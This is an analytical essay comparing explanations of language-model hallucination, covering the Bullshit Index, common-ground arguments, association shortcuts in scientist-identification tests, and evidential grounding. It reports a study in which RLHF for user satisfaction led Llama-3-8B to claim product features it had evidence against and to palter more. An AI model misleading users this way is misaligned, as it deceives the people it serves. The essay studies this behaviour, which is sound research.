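The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from *bullshit*. Liars pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it, whereas bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Frankfurt's explanation that bullshit need not be false, because it misrepresents what the speaker is up to. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading may fill an essay with claims that happen to be right.

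The post discusses a 2024 paper of the same name by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who apply the idea to ChatGPT. They distinguish *soft bullshit*, where the speaker is indifferent to truth, from *hard bullshit*, where the speaker also tries to mislead people about their motives. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have reflect a design for producing convincing text.

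Mácha replies that human bullshitters understand what truth is and could speak truthfully if they wanted to, whereas a model has no concept of truth and so can't disregard it. This is a fair objection to the charge of hard bullshit, but soft bullshit requires only the absence of concern. A more serious problem is that the soft charge applies to every answer. If a model is equally indifferent to truth when it answers rightly and wrongly, its indifference doesn't explain why some answers are wrong.

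*Machine Bullshit* avoids this problem by treating indifference as a matter of degree. Its *Bullshit Index* compares the probability $p$ that a model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question with whether the model asserts the statement ($y=1$) or denies it ($y=0$) elsewhere:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_{y=1} - \mu_{y=0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_{y=1}$ and $\mu_{y=0}$ are the average probabilities of the statements it asserts and denies, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserts.

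Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, $r$ is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, $r$ is zero and the index is 1. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar's statements still depend on what the liar believes.

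The formula does not include whether an answer is true. When a model gives a false title, the study calls the answer an honest mistake if the model rates the title as probably right, and bullshit if the model rates it as improbable.

In the main experiment, an assistant helped a user shop for a product with a particular feature. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product: that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. They then measured how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction:

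| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This tests tracking directly, because only the evidence changes. Before RLHF, the model made the claim 76 percentage points more often when it learned that the product had the feature than when it learned that the product lacked it. After RLHF, the difference was only 30 points. The index also rose by 0.285, and the study interprets this as a sign that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

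That interpretation treats multiple-choice answers as the model's beliefs, although they are also outputs and may depend on the format. The models were also small, and the reward encouraged pleasing the user. Still, the result counts against the view that models are indifferent to truth by design. The same network depended on the evidence much more before RLHF than after, so the degree of indifference depends on training.

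Indifference to truth also covers more than hallucination. It includes paltering, which is misleading people with literally true statements, and a model could do this often without hallucinating. In the study, paltering was the most harmful form of bullshit after RLHF, and its estimated harm to users had nearly doubled.

### Word patterns without shared facts

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) traces hallucination to the lack of a *common ground*, the facts that people in a conversation assume they share. For example, a listener understands that "he" in "he will come" means Fred because both people know that Fred is the only man around. The common ground also includes the kind of conversation they are having. People expect each other to stick to the truth when discussing history but not when telling fairy stories.

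Worden argues that models have only patterns of words, learned from people who did have common ground. A model therefore has no stable facts about dissertations and no shared understanding that the user wants a real title. As another example, Worden claims that a language model can recite the rules of chess but can't complete a game without breaking them, because it can't compare its next move with the rules.

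The claim about chess is easy to test, but Worden reports no test of it. The more general claim, that networks have only word patterns, conflicts with the results from Othello-GPT, which learned only from records of moves yet represented the board. Those results show that learning from sequences can produce more than patterns in those sequences, though success with a small, fixed game doesn't show that larger models have a reliable picture of the world.

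Models also respond to the kind of conversation they are in. For instance, GPT-5-mini declined most questions in a factual test but answered nearly all of them when told to make its best guess. This doesn't amount to full common ground with the user, but it is hard to explain unless the model can distinguish a request for facts from a request for guesses.

Worden proposes putting a conventional program between the user and the model. The program would store facts about the physical and social world, translate the model's words into the same form and block anything that conflicted with those facts. Worden wants conventional software because engineers can prove how it will behave. If a program multiplies by looking up answers in an unstructured table, passing 120 tests is little evidence that it is reliable, because any untested entry might be wrong. Worden thinks the same is true of a neural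 network.

That is a good reason to want a checker, but it concerns how confident we can be in a system rather than what causes its errors. The program would also need a record of Kalai's dissertation to confirm or correct the title. Without one, it could at most block the answer as unsupported.

### Associations that outweigh the evidence

A model might also have the right facts and fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a description that would fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, except that it says the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", which rules out Einstein. A model may still answer Einstein because his name and relativity often appear together in its training text.

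Their theory compares two associations that a prompt activates, the right one and a tempting shortcut. If $\pi_*$ and $\pi_s$ are how often the two occur in training, then approximately

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*}$$

If the shortcut is 20 times as common, the model is at least about 20 times as likely to follow it. But the proof assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations, which comes close to assuming that the model ignores the evidence. A more general version lets the prompt change the weights by a limited factor. If the prompt favours the right answer by up to 10 to 1, the shortcut is still at least twice as likely as the right answer, but at 50 to 1 the right answer can become more likely.

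The experiment is more informative than the theorem. Hu and colleagues used Wikipedia profiles to find pairs of similar scientists. For each of 2,925 questions, Gemini wrote a description that roughly fitted both scientists and added a fact that ruled one of them out. The models had to choose between the two names without using tools. In a second condition, the prompt also included both profiles. To find out whether the models could answer questions about the deciding fact in isolation, the researchers also asked one about each scientist.

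| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Names-only errors where both separate answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
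| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

In 36 to 80 per cent of the errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but ignorance is unlikely to explain all of these errors. Gemini's low error rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions.

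The experiment doesn't show that common associations caused the errors. Hu and colleagues had no access to the training text, so they couldn't count how often the associations occurred. They also tested whether models simply chose the more famous name, measuring fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude with low thinking erred in 17.4 per cent of those cases and 34.2 per cent of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts are more specific, such as a link between a person and a prize, but this remains untested.

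A second test used 500 everyday choices, and error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek. A similar question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The deciding information was in the test prompts, so models that erred had failed to act on it. Their errors were bad recommendations rather than false statements of fact, so they are evidence more about how models use information than about hallucination.

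### One invented title, five accounts

None of these writers discusses Kalai's dissertation, and Hu and colleagues explicitly leave open-ended fabrication outside their study. But each account can be extended to it, along with the statistical account that Kalai and colleagues give:

| Account | What went wrong | What would fix it | If the model can search | If training rewards abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
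| Missing propositions | The model had no way to represent a title as true or false | A separate representation of each fact | Little improvement | Little improvement, since it can't tell which titles are true |
| Indifference to truth | Training favoured a convincing answer | Rewards that depend on accuracy | Improvement only if the answer depends on what the search finds | Fewer errors if the indifference comes from the rewards |
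| No shared facts | The model had word patterns and no facts to check them against | A conventional program with a veto | Little improvement without the veto | Unreliable abstention |
| Overriding associations | Associations with the author or the field outweighed the real title | Comparing the answer with facts the model gives separately | Large improvement if the source states the title clearly | Fewer errors if the model notices a conflict |
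| Statistical | The model had stored the title poorly or not at all, and guessing scored better than abstaining | Marking schemes that penalise errors | Improvement when the search finds the title | Fewer errors, and perhaps fewer right answers |

The evidence on search goes against the first account. Mácha concludes that combining models with search is ineffective against hallucination because the models still don't represent truth. But adding the scientists' profiles removed nearly all the errors without changing how the models represented anything. Using supplied profiles is easier than doing a real search, but even the legal research tools of 2024, which still made errors, did better than GPT-4 without a legal database.

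The evidence on abstention favours the statistical account. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, mostly by declining more questions, and this didn't require a symbolic world model or a separate vector for each fact. However, the statistical account explains the errors about the scientists less well. It can attribute them to a poor model, but the idea of overriding associations at least suggests why a model would fail to use a fact it can supply on request.

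Different models might invent the same title for different reasons. One could find out with four further prompts, each in a new conversation:

1. **Supply the author's CV.** If the model now gives the right title, it had lacked the evidence or failed to retrieve it.
2. **List the real title among several invented ones.** If the model reliably picks the real one, it had stored some information about the title and not used it.
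3. **Ask how likely the invented title is to be right.** A low rating suggests indifference, and a high one suggests an honest mistake.
4. **Announce a heavy penalty for errors.** If the model now abstains, the original answer was partly a response to incentives.

### Reference or evidence?

If a model's words don't refer to anything, then "Paris" doesn't refer when the model correctly names it as the capital of France, and neither does "Sydney" when the model wrongly names it as the capital of Australia. A lack of reference shared by both answers cannot alone explain why one is right and the other wrong.

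Answers differ in their evidential grounding, from "Paris", which many documents support, to an invented dissertation title, which nothing supports. This difference also helps predict error rates. An unsupported guess about a birthday is nearly always wrong, while one between two equally likely answers is right half the time.

The experiment with the scientists comes close to separating the two kinds of grounding. Each name either referred to the same person in both conditions or referred to no one in both. Adding the profiles changed only the evidence, and Claude's errors with low thinking fell from 699 to 5. Where Claude had answered both separate questions correctly, it apparently already had the evidence, but its wrong answers still lacked evidential grounding because they didn't depend on that evidence.

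Whether every hallucination is a failure of grounding depends on the definition. On Šekrst's broader definition, which includes unverifiable truths, every hallucination is a failure of evidential grounding. If a hallucination has to be false, missing evidence causes hallucinations, but not all of them, since a model can faithfully repeat a misprinted date. Missing evidence also doesn't always lead to a hallucination in this sense, because the model may guess correctly.

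The best reply for defenders of the referential account is that it explains why models are prone to error, not why a particular answer is wrong. A weak immune system helps explain why a patient is often ill, even though it is just as weak on days when the patient is well. Similarly, a system that never deals with things directly may have few opportunities to discover its mistakes. This hypothesis is reasonable, and the word "alone" in the argument above allows for it.

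To test whether models hallucinate because they lack contact with the world, researchers would have to give a model more contact without also giving it more evidence about the questions they ask. A robot that sees a cup gains both, so they would have to ask it about things it hasn't seen. Existing examples give some reason to doubt the hypothesis. People's words refer to things in the world if anyone's do, but people still misremember and make things up. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database and a calculator that never hallucinates, although it has had no contact with the things in its database.

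Defenders could also say that only some answers lack reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce internal states about the world only in limited areas, so a model might have states about Paris but none about an obscure dissertation. But on their account, what a state is about depends on what training selected it for. Adding the profiles to the prompt almost eliminated the errors without retraining the models.
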